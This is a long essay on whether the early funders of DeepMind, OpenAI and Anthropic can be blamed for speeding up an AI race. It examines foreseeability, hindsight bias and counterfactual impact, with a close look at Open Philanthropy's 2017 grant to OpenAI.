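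Even the critics who now look prescient got important things wrong. Hoffman thought it more likely than not that DeepMind and OpenAI were working on the wrong problems. Alexander's main fear was that OpenAI would give its discoveries away, but OpenAI later kept most of them to itself. AI has progressed fast, but over years rather than the month in his example. The warnings a funder could have weighed in 2017 were partly right and came from people who were themselves unsure. Hoffman wrote that he would not be surprised if his opinion changed a lot after he published it.

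Anyone deciding later whether to back a lab still at least had reason to answer the warnings. They were public, they explained how a new lab could do harm, and they came from several people who did not simply repeat one another.

### When not knowing is a fault

Some funders may never have thought about a race. Whether that excuses them depends on why they didn't. A landlord whose boiler leaks poisonous gas is innocent if an engineer passed it last month. If he has ignored reminders about the inspection for three years, he is to blame, even though he did not know about the leak.

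Philosophers call the careless landlord's ignorance culpable. In 1983 Holly Smith analysed cases like his as a failure to find something out, followed by a harmful act done in ignorance. As far as the landlord knew, he did nothing wrong by lighting the boiler, but he was at fault for ignoring the reminders.

For a funder, the equivalent fault is failing to ask how rivals will react to a new lab. The failure is blameworthy if the funder had some reason to ask, if finding out would have taken little effort compared with what was at stake, if an honest enquiry would probably have turned up the risk, and if the decision depended on the answer. A funder who would have invested regardless has the different fault of not caring about the risk.

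A funder whose first estimate favours a lab may still have reason to enquire further. In the earlier invented example, a lab with a chance *p* of setting off a race was worth 100 − 1,100*p*, against 20 for safety research. At *p* = 5% the lab is worth 45 and looks like the better choice. But suppose further enquiry would show that the risk is either 1% or 9%, with equal probability. At 1% the lab is worth 89, and the funder should back it. At 9% it is worth only 1, and the research is better. A funder who enquires first can therefore expect (89 + 20) ÷ 2 = 54.5, compared with 45 otherwise. Skipping the enquiry is a mistake if it costs less than the difference of 9.5.

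Zimmerman argues for a stricter condition, that people are to blame for their ignorance only if it goes back to a moment when they knew they were doing wrong, for example if the landlord saw a reminder, knew he should act on it and threw it away. A funder who never considered the possibility of a race would then be blameless. Critics find this too kind to complacent people, who would escape blame because they never bothered to question what they were doing.

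A funder who looked into the risks could have found more in 2015 than in 2011. In 2011 a DeepMind investor could have found published arguments that AI might be dangerous, including two from 2008 that Armstrong and colleagues cite, but not their model of how extra teams add to the danger. By 2015 a donor could have read that model in an afternoon. Bostrom co-wrote it, and several of OpenAI's backers already knew his other work, so not having heard the argument would be a weak excuse for them on any standard but Zimmerman's strict one. Donors with no connection to those circles had less reason to look, though they would have found Alexander's essay if they had searched for criticism in the weeks after OpenAI's launch.

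By 2021 backers no longer had even that excuse. For an investment as large as FTX's in Anthropic, spending a few days reading the company's critics would have been very little effort.

### How foreseeable it was for each lab

The evidence supports a different verdict on each lab:

| Lab | AI could be dangerous | A new lab could speed up a race | What actually happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2010–14 | Foreseeable, and Tallinn foresaw it | Weakly foreseeable | Not foreseeable |
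| OpenAI, 2015 | Foreseeable, and Musk foresaw it | Strongly foreseeable for Musk, moderately for other donors | Mostly not foreseeable |
| Anthropic, 2021 | Foreseeable | Strongly foreseeable | Partly foreseeable |

A careful investor in DeepMind could have foreseen that success would attract imitators, as it does in most industries. But the lab had few rivals and seemed unlikely to succeed, and investors had no earlier AI race to learn from. If Tallinn remembers his dilemma correctly, he deserves a somewhat harsher judgment than Thiel, because he saw that his money might speed up AI development and thought that speed was dangerous.

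The finding about Musk, who backed OpenAI, is the most secure because it rests on what he wrote at the time. He knew he was helping to set up a competitor to DeepMind, and within a month he had read a warning that the plan could backfire. Whether he was wrong to go ahead depends on how dangerous it would have been to leave DeepMind without a serious rival. OpenAI's corporate donors are harder to judge, because a nonprofit that promised to share its research could easily have looked to them like the opposite of an arms race.

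Anthropic's investors had the model, the published criticism and OpenAI's history. They could also foresee the commercial pressure, though hardly its scale. Some may have had good reasons to invest despite the risk of a race, but by 2021 none could reasonably say that the risk was unforeseeable.

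## Does what OpenAI became show that Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant was a mistake?

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and published its reasons. By the spring of 2026, OpenAI was a business worth $852 billion, according to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*, and its board had tried and failed to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman. Some people who worry about AI now regard the grant as a blunder. They may be right, but what OpenAI became supports that conclusion only if such results follow bad decisions more often than good ones.

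### What the foundation thought it was buying

OpenAI had asked for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed $10 million a year for three years in general support, along with a board seat for Karnofsky. The foundation expected the money to do some good by itself but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" the partnership, especially the chance to influence how OpenAI handled safety and governance.

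Only a few organisations outside universities and government were openly trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The foundation thought people who wanted to make AI safer would need those organisations as places to do research and as a source of credibility. OpenAI and DeepMind seemed to be the leading ones. Vicarious might have been another, but it published too little for the foundation to tell.

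Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), study of the policy problems AI might cause, and good basic research.

The grant was much larger than the foundation's others in AI safety. The foundation explained that it was willing to spend a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It also thought nobody could plan well for events more than ten years away, so it preferred to be close to a leading lab rather than bet on one line of research.

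The foundation also disclosed a past disagreement with OpenAI. At its launch, OpenAI had stressed spreading AI as widely as possible, while the foundation thought labs might need to keep some breakthroughs secure. OpenAI had since moved towards that view, and the foundation no longer knew of any clear disagreement, though it expected new ones. It cited Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* for OpenAI's original position, so it knew of the best-known criticism of the lab.

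At the end of the page, Open Philanthropy discloses that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The foundation also says it relied largely on its technical advisers to judge which labs were leading, so some of its advice about OpenAI may have come from OpenAI's own staff. It spoke to other labs and to safety organisations too, which reduces the problem. Anyone could have raised this objection in March 2017, and it would be just as strong if OpenAI had turned out to be very cautious.

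The foundation does not address on the page whether a stronger OpenAI would make DeepMind hurry, or bring powerful AI closer. It said it could not easily convey all its thinking about the size of the grant, so its staff may have discussed this privately. They had good reason to, because Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model came from the Future of Humanity Institute, which the foundation lists on the same page as another of its grantees.

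### The reviews that nobody outside has seen

Open Philanthropy planned an informal review every year and a deeper one after three years, before deciding whether to renew the grant. It would ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities or to its own thinking, whether OpenAI was still a leading lab, and how far the two organisations still agreed. A renewal would be justified only if OpenAI looked like a significant force for reducing risk, or if Karnofsky's involvement was visibly helping it become one.

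The three years ended in March 2020, but in 2025 the page still listed these reviews as plans and gave no results. The foundation may have done them privately, since a director cannot freely publish what happens in board meetings. But it had already publicly assessed a grant about one twenty-fifth the size of OpenAI's. In April 2017, a month after the OpenAI announcement, Open Philanthropy (2017) published a report on its $1,186,000 contribution to a Future of Life Institute programme of AI safety research, with sections on the effect of its involvement and the lessons it had learned.

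A review from 2018 or 2020 would be better evidence than anything written since, because ChatGPT and the attempt to remove Altman could not have influenced it. Without one, outsiders must rely almost entirely on recollections. Moskovitz, whose money funds the foundation, has reread messages from the period and discussed them with Karnofsky. Moskovitz says Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. He added that it is hard to show what difference any one director makes.

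### What happened to the board seat

Karnofsky never had much formal power. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* shows that tax filings list six directors at the end of 2017, including Karnofsky. After Musk left in February 2018, the three directors besides Karnofsky on Loeber's list were all founders of OpenAI. Reid Hoffman joined the board the next month.

In 2021 Karnofsky left the board, citing a possible conflict of interest, because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic. The foundation could hardly have predicted in 2017 that she would co-found a rival. But it knew then that Karnofsky, who would hold its board seat, was about to marry the sister of a senior OpenAI researcher, and it did not explain on the grant page what would happen to the seat if that became a problem.

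Helen Toner, a former analyst at Open Philanthropy, joined the board the same year. In *Why aren't you freaking out about OpenAI?*, a forum discussion from around that time, one participant found it "pretty wild" that Karnofsky had left the board, since so much of the case for the grant had depended on his seat. Others pointed out that the grant had covered only three years and that Karnofsky might have agreed to Toner as his replacement. Loeber speculates that Karnofsky recommended her. Nobody has shown that the foundation had a right to choose his successor.

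In the spring of 2023, Altman insisted that Reid Hoffman leave the board, according to people who spoke to Albergotti (2023, *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board*). That November, four of the six remaining directors, including Toner, voted to remove Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. OpenAI then reconfigured its board, which Altman later rejoined (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*), and Toner was no longer a director.

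The vote to dismiss Altman suggests that the board seat had some value, though people often cite this episode as proof that it was worthless. If whoever held Toner's seat had sided with Altman, the board would have split three to three and he would have kept his job. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him but could not make the staff stay. OpenAI had no shares to give its staff in 2017, but by the time of the vote many of them had a large financial stake in the company.

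The 2017 grant is only one of several decisions that could have been mistaken. One later commenter thought $30 million for the board seat still looked reasonable, and that the real mistake was failing to keep it. Others blame the way Karnofsky used his position. In 2022, after he had left the board, someone asked him about agreements that stopped former OpenAI employees from criticising the company. He replied that he did not know whether OpenAI used them and had not signed one. A critic thought he should have asked his contacts there. Even if the critic is right, that is a fault in his conduct in 2022 and only weak evidence about whether the foundation should have made the grant five years earlier.

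### Karnofsky's defence

In *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, a podcast interview from January 2023, Patel asked Karnofsky about the risk that some of his grants did harm. Karnofsky said that faster AI progress was bad, all else being equal, because it left less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than the company that would otherwise have taken its place. He also wanted people to judge the grant separately from OpenAI, since much of the grant's purpose was to give Open Philanthropy a part in OpenAI's early decisions. The transcript is garbled where he gives his overall verdict, but he seems to have counted the grant among the foundation's better ones.

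He gave this defence ten months before the board tried and failed to remove Altman, so he could not take that failure into account. He said the foundation tried to avoid acting on a theory that was wrong "in a way that we could have known" with a little more homework, and that after doing that homework it would accept some unintended harm as unavoidable. This standard depends on what a funder could have known before making the grant, and it is demanding because the funder must look for ways the grant could backfire.

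Other people's judgments of the grant changed with the news. In July 2023, Remmelt asked an online forum what the early funding had achieved (*What did AI Safety’s specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, 2023). Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the OpenAI grant was quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had made, because the board seat had made OpenAI easier to influence and led to more emphasis on alignment. Nick Laing objected that Greenblatt had not considered whether the grant sped up an AI race, and that the grant page didn't address this either.

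OpenAI had just promised to spend 20% of its computing power on alignment over four years, and another participant thought this alone made the grant worthwhile. In November, Will Aldred pointed out that the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had already secured. If the computing power used for training kept growing about 4.2-fold a year, it would be roughly 310 times as large after four years, making the promised amount tiny by comparison. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for the work in May 2024. Anyone judging the 2017 grant by its results would have had to revise their verdict, even though the decision itself was the same.

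### Was it obviously a bad idea?

In *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*, a 2024 thread on the forum LessWrong, Fowler argued against the grant. He said that OpenAI was plainly not giving safety enough priority over building more capable AI, and that this had always been the default outcome. Because people seldom turn down enormous profits and power, he argued, funders should have been very sceptical of promises from a group that planned to build AGI. He also wanted consequences for the people responsible.

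The first reply came from Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He quoted the grant page's statement that most of the benefit would come from the partnership with OpenAI. He thought that even if OpenAI was bad, Fowler still had to explain why the grant was bad.

Fowler objected that the grant seemed to have achieved little on governance, since the board had been unable to remove Altman. He said it had also helped OpenAI appear safe, encouraged people to work there, and paid directly for an attempt to build AGI. The same money, he said, could have run a safety organisation the size of MIRI for about a decade. Shlegeris asked whether he meant that the grant was so obviously bad, given what was known at the time, that people should think much less of everyone involved, and Fowler said yes.

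Shlegeris replied that Fowler needed to show this and had not come close to doing so. When the board fired Altman, prices on prediction markets (where people bet on future events) implied a real chance that he would not return. If he had not returned, Fowler would presumably not have called the effect on governance underwhelming.

That is a good objection to Fowler's reasoning. He claimed that the grant was bad by the standards of 2017, but one of his main reasons was a 2023 event that could have gone the other way. The markets are much weaker evidence that the grant was good. Their prices reflected the board as it stood in November 2023, which nobody could have predicted when the foundation signed the agreement. People were also betting on whether Altman would return, not whether OpenAI would become safer without him. If he had taken most of the staff to Microsoft, the board would have controlled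 a nearly empty lab.

Fowler replied that Open Philanthropy knew far more about OpenAI than the average bettor. That may be true of the years when Karnofsky was a director, but it is less convincing for 2023, when he had been off the board for two years.

Fowler's claim about the default outcome is his strongest, and the grant page offers some support for it that he did not use. The foundation justified the size of the grant by imagining a future in which transformative AI came early and OpenAI was extraordinarily important. In that future, control of OpenAI would be worth a great deal of money, and its leaders would face the temptation that Fowler describes. A careful funder could have asked in 2017 what would hold OpenAI to its mission in such a future, and whether one vote on the board would be enough. The foundation's published case for the grant does not discuss these questions.

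One commenter in the thread agreed with most of Fowler's premises but rejected his conclusion, because it can be worth trying to influence something that is hard to influence. Suppose that OpenAI had a 90% chance of going badly without the foundation on its board and an 87% chance with it. The grant would reduce the chance of a bad outcome by three percentage points, which could easily be worth $30 million if the outcome threatened the whole world. But it would still look like a failure 87% of the time. The commenter thought the grant had probably done more harm than good but was still a great decision ex ante.

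Another participant pointed out that if the grant was obviously bad, people should have been saying so at the time. A few people did criticize it. Soon after the announcement, Benjamin Hoffman, in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, disputed the view that $30 million was a bargain because it was only 3% of OpenAI's expected endowment. He argued that if the money meant so little to OpenAI, OpenAI must be getting something else, most obviously the foundation's endorsement. The 3% figure assumed that OpenAI would collect its full $1 billion in pledges, but its donors gave far less, so the money probably mattered more than he thought. His point about endorsement has held up better. Greenblatt, who admired the grant, also thought its main possible downside was that it encouraged people who cared about AI risk to work at OpenAI.

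Another critic in Fowler's thread said he had argued publicly since 2018 that trying to influence the labs from inside would fail because of bad incentives and conflicts of interest. The lack of louder protest does not prove that the grant looked sound. The participant who proposed looking for early critics was new to the field in 2017, and admitted that newcomers like him assumed the field's leaders had good reasons they could not disclose. If many people deferred like this, the foundation would have heard less criticism than its decision deserved.

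### When hindsight is reasonable

Shlegeris objected to judging the grant by a result that could have gone differently. But ignoring the result completely would also be a mistake. The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019) that people who learn an event happened are often right to conclude it was more foreseeable than they had thought.

Hedden defines the supposed bias precisely. Let *H* be a claim, such as "OpenAI will put commerce ahead of safety", and let *E* be how strongly the decision-maker's evidence supported *H*, from 0 to 1. A judge shows hindsight bias if

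P(*E* > *t* | *H*) > P(*E* > *t*)

for some threshold *t*. In words, the judge thinks it more likely that the evidence strongly supported *H* after learning that *H* is true. Hedden gives two independent reasons why this can be rational.

An outcome can help show whether a decision was a mistake because the people judging it seldom have all the evidence the decision-maker had. A railway employee who has worked on a line for years knows things about it that no briefing can convey to a jury. If a train then derails, it becomes somewhat more likely that the employee had seen signs of danger, because evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it. Karnofsky and his colleagues visited OpenAI and talked to its leaders before making the grant, and outsiders do not know what they heard. What OpenAI later became makes it a little more likely that some of what they heard was worrying.

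Hedden's other reason applies even to a judge who has all the evidence, because it can be unclear what the evidence supports. He imagines someone analysing data on a chemical and a rare cancer who cannot remember one step of the formula. Two versions seem equally likely to be correct. One gives a 0.999 chance that an exposed person gets the cancer, and the other gives a 0.001 chance. When an exposed person then gets the cancer, the probability that the first version is correct rises from 50% to 99.9%, because 0.5 × 0.999 ÷ (0.5 × 0.999 + 0.5 × 0.001) = 0.999. The analyst has learned how to read the same data. Similarly, two people could read OpenAI's promises in 2017 and disagree about how much a nonprofit's stated mission was worth. OpenAI's later history is some reason to think that the more sceptical reader understood such promises better.

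Hedden's defence is only partial, since he accepts that people can change their estimates by more than the evidence warrants, or to protect their self-esteem. But he also suggests that if hindsight often makes people's judgments more accurate, efforts to remove it from courtrooms may do harm. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, similarly proposes treating a bad outcome as evidence, weighted by how much it reveals about the decision. *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* extends the argument to people's memories of their own opinions. Someone who trusts their judgment but is unsure what they used to think should conclude, after an event, that they probably expected it a bit more than they had realised.

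The philosopher Mikkel Gerken replied to Hedden in *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* (2024). He reduces Hedden's insights to two principles and argues that psychologists often already recognise these principles, use them in their explanations and design their studies around them. He concludes that ample evidence remains for both hindsight bias and outcome bias.

Two experiments described earlier support Gerken. In Baron and Hershey's roulette experiment, the students knew the odds and there was no private evidence for them to infer, yet they rated the gamble much lower when it lost. Hedden's argument cannot justify that lower rating. In Kneer and Skoczeń's flood story, the ending stopped affecting people's risk estimates once they had read both possible endings. If the flood had been good evidence of a high risk, it should still have counted after they read the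 other version. Kneer and Skoczeń regard the original effect as a systematic distortion.

Hedden and Gerken can both be right about the grant. What OpenAI became may be a reason to think somewhat worse of the decision, while most critics think worse of it than the result justifies.

### How much a bad result proves

Suppose that of 100 funding decisions, 30 were careless and 70 careful, and that 60% of the careless ones and 40% of the careful ones turned out badly. Then 46 decisions turned out badly, 18 of them careless and 28 careful. Someone who knows only that a decision turned out badly should therefore put the probability that it was careless at 18 ÷ 46, or 39%, up from 30% before they learned the result.

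Now suppose that 90% of careless decisions turn out badly but only 10% of careful ones do. There are 27 careless decisions with bad results and 7 careful ones, so a bad result raises the probability of carelessness from 30% to 27 ÷ 34, or 79%. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in light of new evidence. An equally bad result is stronger evidence of carelessness in this example than in the first because carelessness makes a much bigger difference to how things turn out.

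The OpenAI grant seems closer to the first example. OpenAI needed billions of dollars to build the systems it wanted, Musk stopped paying, and in 2023 the staff sided with Altman. A foundation that had prepared carefully would still have had only one vote through all of this. More care might have led to a better agreement about the seat, or a decision to spend the money elsewhere, but it probably would not have kept OpenAI a small nonprofit.

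The foundation's style of giving makes failure even less informative. At a research event in May 2017 (transcribed in Open Philanthropy 2017), Karnofsky described an approach that allowed for several failures and required less evidence than his earlier work recommending charities. He told Patel in 2023 that his job was to find ten things to do and have nine of them "fail embarrassingly", in the hope that the tenth would make up for them. If 90% of careful grants of this kind fail and 95% of careless ones do, a failure raises the probability of carelessness only from 30% to 31%.

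This defence works when a failed grant achieves nothing. It is much weaker if the grant made the world more dangerous, because nine harmful grants could easily outweigh one success. A funder that expects many of its grants to fail has more reason than others to check beforehand what would happen if one did.

### What the risk was, and what the funder could know

People who judge the grant often confuse evidence that it was harmful with evidence that Open Philanthropy should have known it would be. If a bridge collapses a year after an inspector passed it, the collapse is strong evidence that the bridge was unsafe. It is weaker evidence that the inspector should have noticed, because the crack may have been deep inside the concrete.

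Suppose a critic initially thinks there was a 50% chance that OpenAI was a high-risk bet in 2017. The foundation's evidence had a 40% chance of clearly indicating high risk if the bet was high-risk, and a 5% chance if it was not. The overall chance that the foundation had clear warning is then 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 22.5%. If OpenAI's later history raises the critic's estimate that the bet was high-risk from 50% to 80%, the chance that the foundation had clear warning rises only to 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 33%. The critic has learned much more about the risk than about what the foundation had reason to believe.

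Documents from Musk's lawsuit include private notes from 2017, reproduced in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*, in which one of the founders wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", a type of for-profit company with a stated social purpose. OpenAI says that the two were also willing to continue as a nonprofit if it could raise enough money, and that Musk and his staff knew their preference. The notes show that pressure to become a business arose very early, but not that anyone at Open Philanthropy knew about it when the foundation approved the grant.

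Several other pieces of evidence that critics use also date from after the decision:

| Evidence | Date | Could the foundation have used it in March 2017? |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race | 2013 | Yes, but the grant page does not mention it |
| Alexander's essay on OpenAI | December 2015 | Yes, and the grant page cites it |
| OpenAI's realisation that it would need billions | Early 2017 | Only if OpenAI said so |
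| Hoffman's essay on the board seat | Soon after the grant | No |
| OpenAI and Musk agree on a for-profit as the next step | Summer 2017 | No |
| OpenAI's staff force Altman's return | November 2023 | No |

The foundation had more chances to learn after March 2017. Karnofsky was a director that summer, when OpenAI and Musk agreed that the next step was a for-profit company. Because payments were spread over three years, most of the $30 million had probably not yet been paid. What he was told and what he argued for are not public. If he learned about the plan and did nothing, that would be a serious criticism of how the foundation managed the grant. If he pressed for safeguards and failed, that would be evidence that one board seat gave the foundation too little influence, a possibility it could have considered from the start.

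### What the record supports

A defender of the grant can point out that the foundation had a specific theory of how the money would help, explained it publicly, and named the disagreements and personal ties that critics now cite against it. The foundation also recognized years before most people that OpenAI would be extraordinarily important, and it asked for a say in the lab's decisions, which many other early funders did without.

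In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky made the broader charge that the foundation had reached badly mistaken views about how soon AGI would come and how likely it was to end in ruin, and he invited others to correct him. Because he was criticizing the foundation's reasoning, pointing to hindsight bias doesn't fully answer him. But his charge fits the OpenAI grant poorly, because the foundation justified the grant partly by the possibility that transformative AI would come early. One of the foundation's staff, writing as lukeprog, also said in *lukeprog's Quick takes* that there was no single institutional view, and described the view of the danger he himself had held since 2010.

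The best criticisms of the grant do not depend on what OpenAI became. In its published case for the grant, Open Philanthropy did not mention the danger of speeding up an AI race, although a research institute it funded had written about that danger. It predicted that OpenAI might become enormously important but did not discuss what so much money and power would do to a nonprofit. It also relied on advisers who included OpenAI employees, and it gave its seat on OpenAI's board to someone with close family ties to one of those employees. These are faults in the published argument, and some may also have been faults in the decision.

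They don't show that the grant was obviously bad. That would require comparing the likely value of a seat at OpenAI in 2017 with the likely value of the best alternative, such as Fowler's decade of funding for a group like MIRI. Fowler did not make that comparison in detail, and the foundation has not published one. In March 2017, a sensible person could have opposed the grant for reasons that still look good, or supported it without being careless.

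## What has the early funding led to so far?

Anyone who judges the early funders by results has to estimate their counterfactual effect, which is what would be different if they had kept their money. However important a lab became, its funder changed very little if somebody else would have provided the same sum a week later.

### What OpenAI's donors paid for

OpenAI provides the best evidence because American nonprofits have to file public tax returns. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* collects them. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant was worth $10 million a year for three years, which can be compared with what OpenAI raised and spent:

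| Year | Contributions | Spending | $10M as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8M | $11.2M | Before the grant |
| 2017 | $33.2M | $28.7M | 35% |
| 2018 | $49.9M | $51.5M | 19% |
| 2019 | $33.6M | $3.3M | Most staff had moved to the new company |

According to press reports, $7.9 million was a quarter of OpenAI's spending in 2017, which implies a total of about $32 million. The grant would be just under a third of that. The tax filing gives a slightly lower total, so the share was slightly higher. OpenAI ended 2017 with net assets of $7.1 million. If the foundation paid in equal instalments, OpenAI would have ended the year about $3 million short without the grant, unless it had spent less or found another donor.

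OpenAI probably could have replaced Open Philanthropy as a funder, judging by what happened when Musk stopped paying. He had been giving $5 million a quarter, a rate equal to about 70% of OpenAI's spending in 2017. Altman testified in 2026 that losing this money left OpenAI very little time before it ran out of funds, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). He also told jurors that people wondered how Musk's exit would affect its funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. But Altman and Brockman raised about $50 million from charitable donors, and contributions in 2018 were one and a half times those in 2017.

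By then, though, OpenAI could show donors that its software had beaten top human players at the video game Dota 2 in 2017. In January 2018, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Brockman told Musk that the people he was talking to had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. Money given in 2016 was probably harder to replace, although OpenAI had other options even then. In September 2016, Altman sent Musk draft terms under which Microsoft would supply $60 million of computing for $10 million.

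One email suggests that Open Philanthropy might have had a much larger effect. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, who was advising OpenAI, told Musk what Altman had said about his fundraising prospects. According to Altman, Karnofsky was "irked" by the move towards a for-profit and might give more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million, but Karnofsky had made no firm commitment. This account is second-hand, but it indicates that Karnofsky knew of the plan and disliked it. A gift of that size could have covered about two years of spending at the 2018 rate and might have postponed OpenAI's turn to investors, but it would have been far less than the billions OpenAI thought it needed.

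OpenAI (2019) announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in July 2019, 33 times Open Philanthropy's whole grant. If the early donations made a lasting difference, it was mainly by keeping OpenAI running, or helping it grow faster, until investors like Microsoft arrived.

Musk also contributed more than money. He testified that he came up with the idea and the name, recruited the key people and provided all the initial funding, according to Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026). He recruited Sutskever from Google, and said he was the only one who could get Microsoft's chief executive on the phone. Altman told the same court that Musk had supplied only 28% of the nonprofit's funding from 2015 to 2020, California Insider reported. That percentage fits the tax filings, but it is little help in judging whether OpenAI would have started without him.

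Both men had an interest in the answer. Musk was suing over a charity he said others had stolen, so it helped him to seem indispensable, while it helped OpenAI's defence if he seemed replaceable. But if Musk is right that OpenAI would not exist without him, he is more open to blame than any other donor for what it became.

### Would Anthropic have found other investors?

Tallinn gave his fullest defence of investing in Anthropic in an online exchange with critics. He argued that its founders had no trouble raising money, and that if he had refused, venture capitalists would most likely have funded them from the start, as they had funded several other companies started by former OpenAI staff. Anthropic might even have got a better price for its shares that way. He thought the founders chose investors like him because they did not want profit-seeking to play a big part in their early strategy.

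If that is right, Tallinn's money had more effect on who owned Anthropic than on whether it existed. This fits his plan to displace investors who did not care about safety. Semafor says he pursued that plan by putting more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups. He says he spends the proceeds of his AI investments on AI safety. His grants through one fund rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and he says about half his giving happens outside that fund. He also argues that he will have more to give in scenarios where AI advances fastest, which is when safety work needs the money most.

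He admits that argument has a practical weakness. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so if AI advances very fast, the money may arrive too late to pay for anything. It is also unclear how much of his giving so far has come from Anthropic, since he says his giving also depends on cryptocurrency prices.

Some evidence suggests that raising money was harder than he remembers. According to the title of a podcast with an early Anthropic investor, 20VC's *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026), 21 of 22 venture capitalists turned the company down. The title does not specify the funding round. But Anthropic needed only one to agree. If each investor had a 1 in 22 chance of saying yes, independently of the others, then asking 22 would produce at least one yes 64% of the time, and asking 66 would do so 95% of the time. Investors copy each other, so the real odds were probably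 worse. Even so, if Tallinn had refused, Anthropic would most likely have started later or with less money, and a few months' delay can matter in a race.

A better reply from critics is that Anthropic received more than money. One critic argued that most of its early talent went there because people known for worrying about AI safety seemed to endorse it. An ordinary venture capitalist could have invested as much as Tallinn without bringing his reputation. Tallinn accepts that having investors like him may have helped with early recruitment, though he is unsure. Nobody seems to have measured this effect. The founders also had their own reputations in AI safety, so they might have attracted the same people whoever funded them.

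Ryan Greenblatt, who praised the OpenAI grant in the 2023 forum discussion, also thought people mattered more than money there. He guessed that people who had joined OpenAI because they cared about AI's long-term dangers had sped up the arrival of advanced AI by six months to three years. He thought the $30 million itself had a tiny effect by comparison. He did not think the grant was the reason most of those people were there. But if it persuaded even a few talented researchers to join, that could have had a larger effect than the salaries it paid.

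FTX's investment may have been the hardest to replace. Tallinn's argument is about Anthropic's first round, which he led. In the second, FTX's $500 million would account for 86% of the $580 million raised. ChatGPT had not yet come out, and few investors were offering that much to a company with around 40 employees. So Bankman-Fried, who had no vote at Anthropic, may have done more to speed it up than Tallinn.

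### When every funder can say it

Suppose a lab needs $20 million to start, and three funders each give it $10 million. Each can truthfully say that the lab would have started without their own $10 million, because the other two gave enough. If making no difference clears a funder of responsibility, then none of the three is responsible for the lab, even though it would not exist if all three had pulled out.

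One way to avoid this result is to ask what would have happened if everyone who reasoned the same way had refused. Tallinn concedes that his investing can fairly be criticized on this test. He described it using functional decision theory, by which he loosely means choosing a policy for people like himself instead of a single act. Wei Dai, who had turned Anthropic down, did not want to rely on that theory. Dai suspected that people's decisions are too loosely connected for one person's choice to tell us much about another's. Dai had refused for more ordinary reasons, such as not wanting to take part in something that seemed to make the world more dangerous, and a person can have that reason even if refusing changes nothing.

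Tallinn's excuse also depends on who would have invested in his place. If the only alternatives were people with similar fears, he and they might all have agreed to stay out, and Anthropic might never have started. But if a venture capitalist without those fears was ready to invest, such an agreement would only have given the shares to that investor. So if Tallinn is right about the venture capitalists, his excuse is a stronger answer to the charge that people like him created Anthropic than the three-funder example suggests.

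The investor would also have to be very confident that others would fund the lab anyway. Suppose he thinks the lab will do 1,000 units of harm and is 90% sure that others will fund it if he doesn't. Refusing would still have a 10% chance of preventing that harm, so investing does an expected 100 units of harm and needs a benefit at least that large to justify it.

If Tallinn is excused because Anthropic would have raised the money anyway, he also can't take much credit for its safety research. A defender who says an investment was too small to start a race can't consistently say it made AI safer, unless the investor did something besides pay, such as advising the founders or giving the profits away.

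### From DeepMind to OpenAI to Anthropic

If each lab helped bring about the next, as critics say, DeepMind's investors are partly responsible for OpenAI and Anthropic too. The evidence for the link from DeepMind to OpenAI and the evidence for the link from OpenAI to Anthropic are not equally good.

OpenAI's founders wanted to beat Google, which owned DeepMind. DeepMind particularly worried Musk, who wrote in February 2016, before he had a court case to win, that it was causing him "extreme mental stress". His testimony in 2026 had a different emphasis. He said OpenAI existed because Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than AI. According to Musk, Page also said it would be fine for AI to wipe out humanity as long as the AI survived.

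If Page's attitude was what alarmed Musk, Musk might have founded OpenAI even if DeepMind had gone bankrupt in 2012. Google had a second large AI group, Google Brain. Sutskever estimated in 2017 that Brain had around 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, and that DeepMind had rented 5,000 of them for AlphaGo, its Go-playing program. DeepMind probably made OpenAI more likely and made it start sooner, but there were other reasons to found OpenAI.

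OpenAI in turn helped the rival it was meant to restrain. Sutskever reported in July 2017 that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's published algorithms directly in its own research. Six months later Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, warned Musk that a lab unable to compete "might in fact be making things worse" by publishing its work, because Google could copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale.

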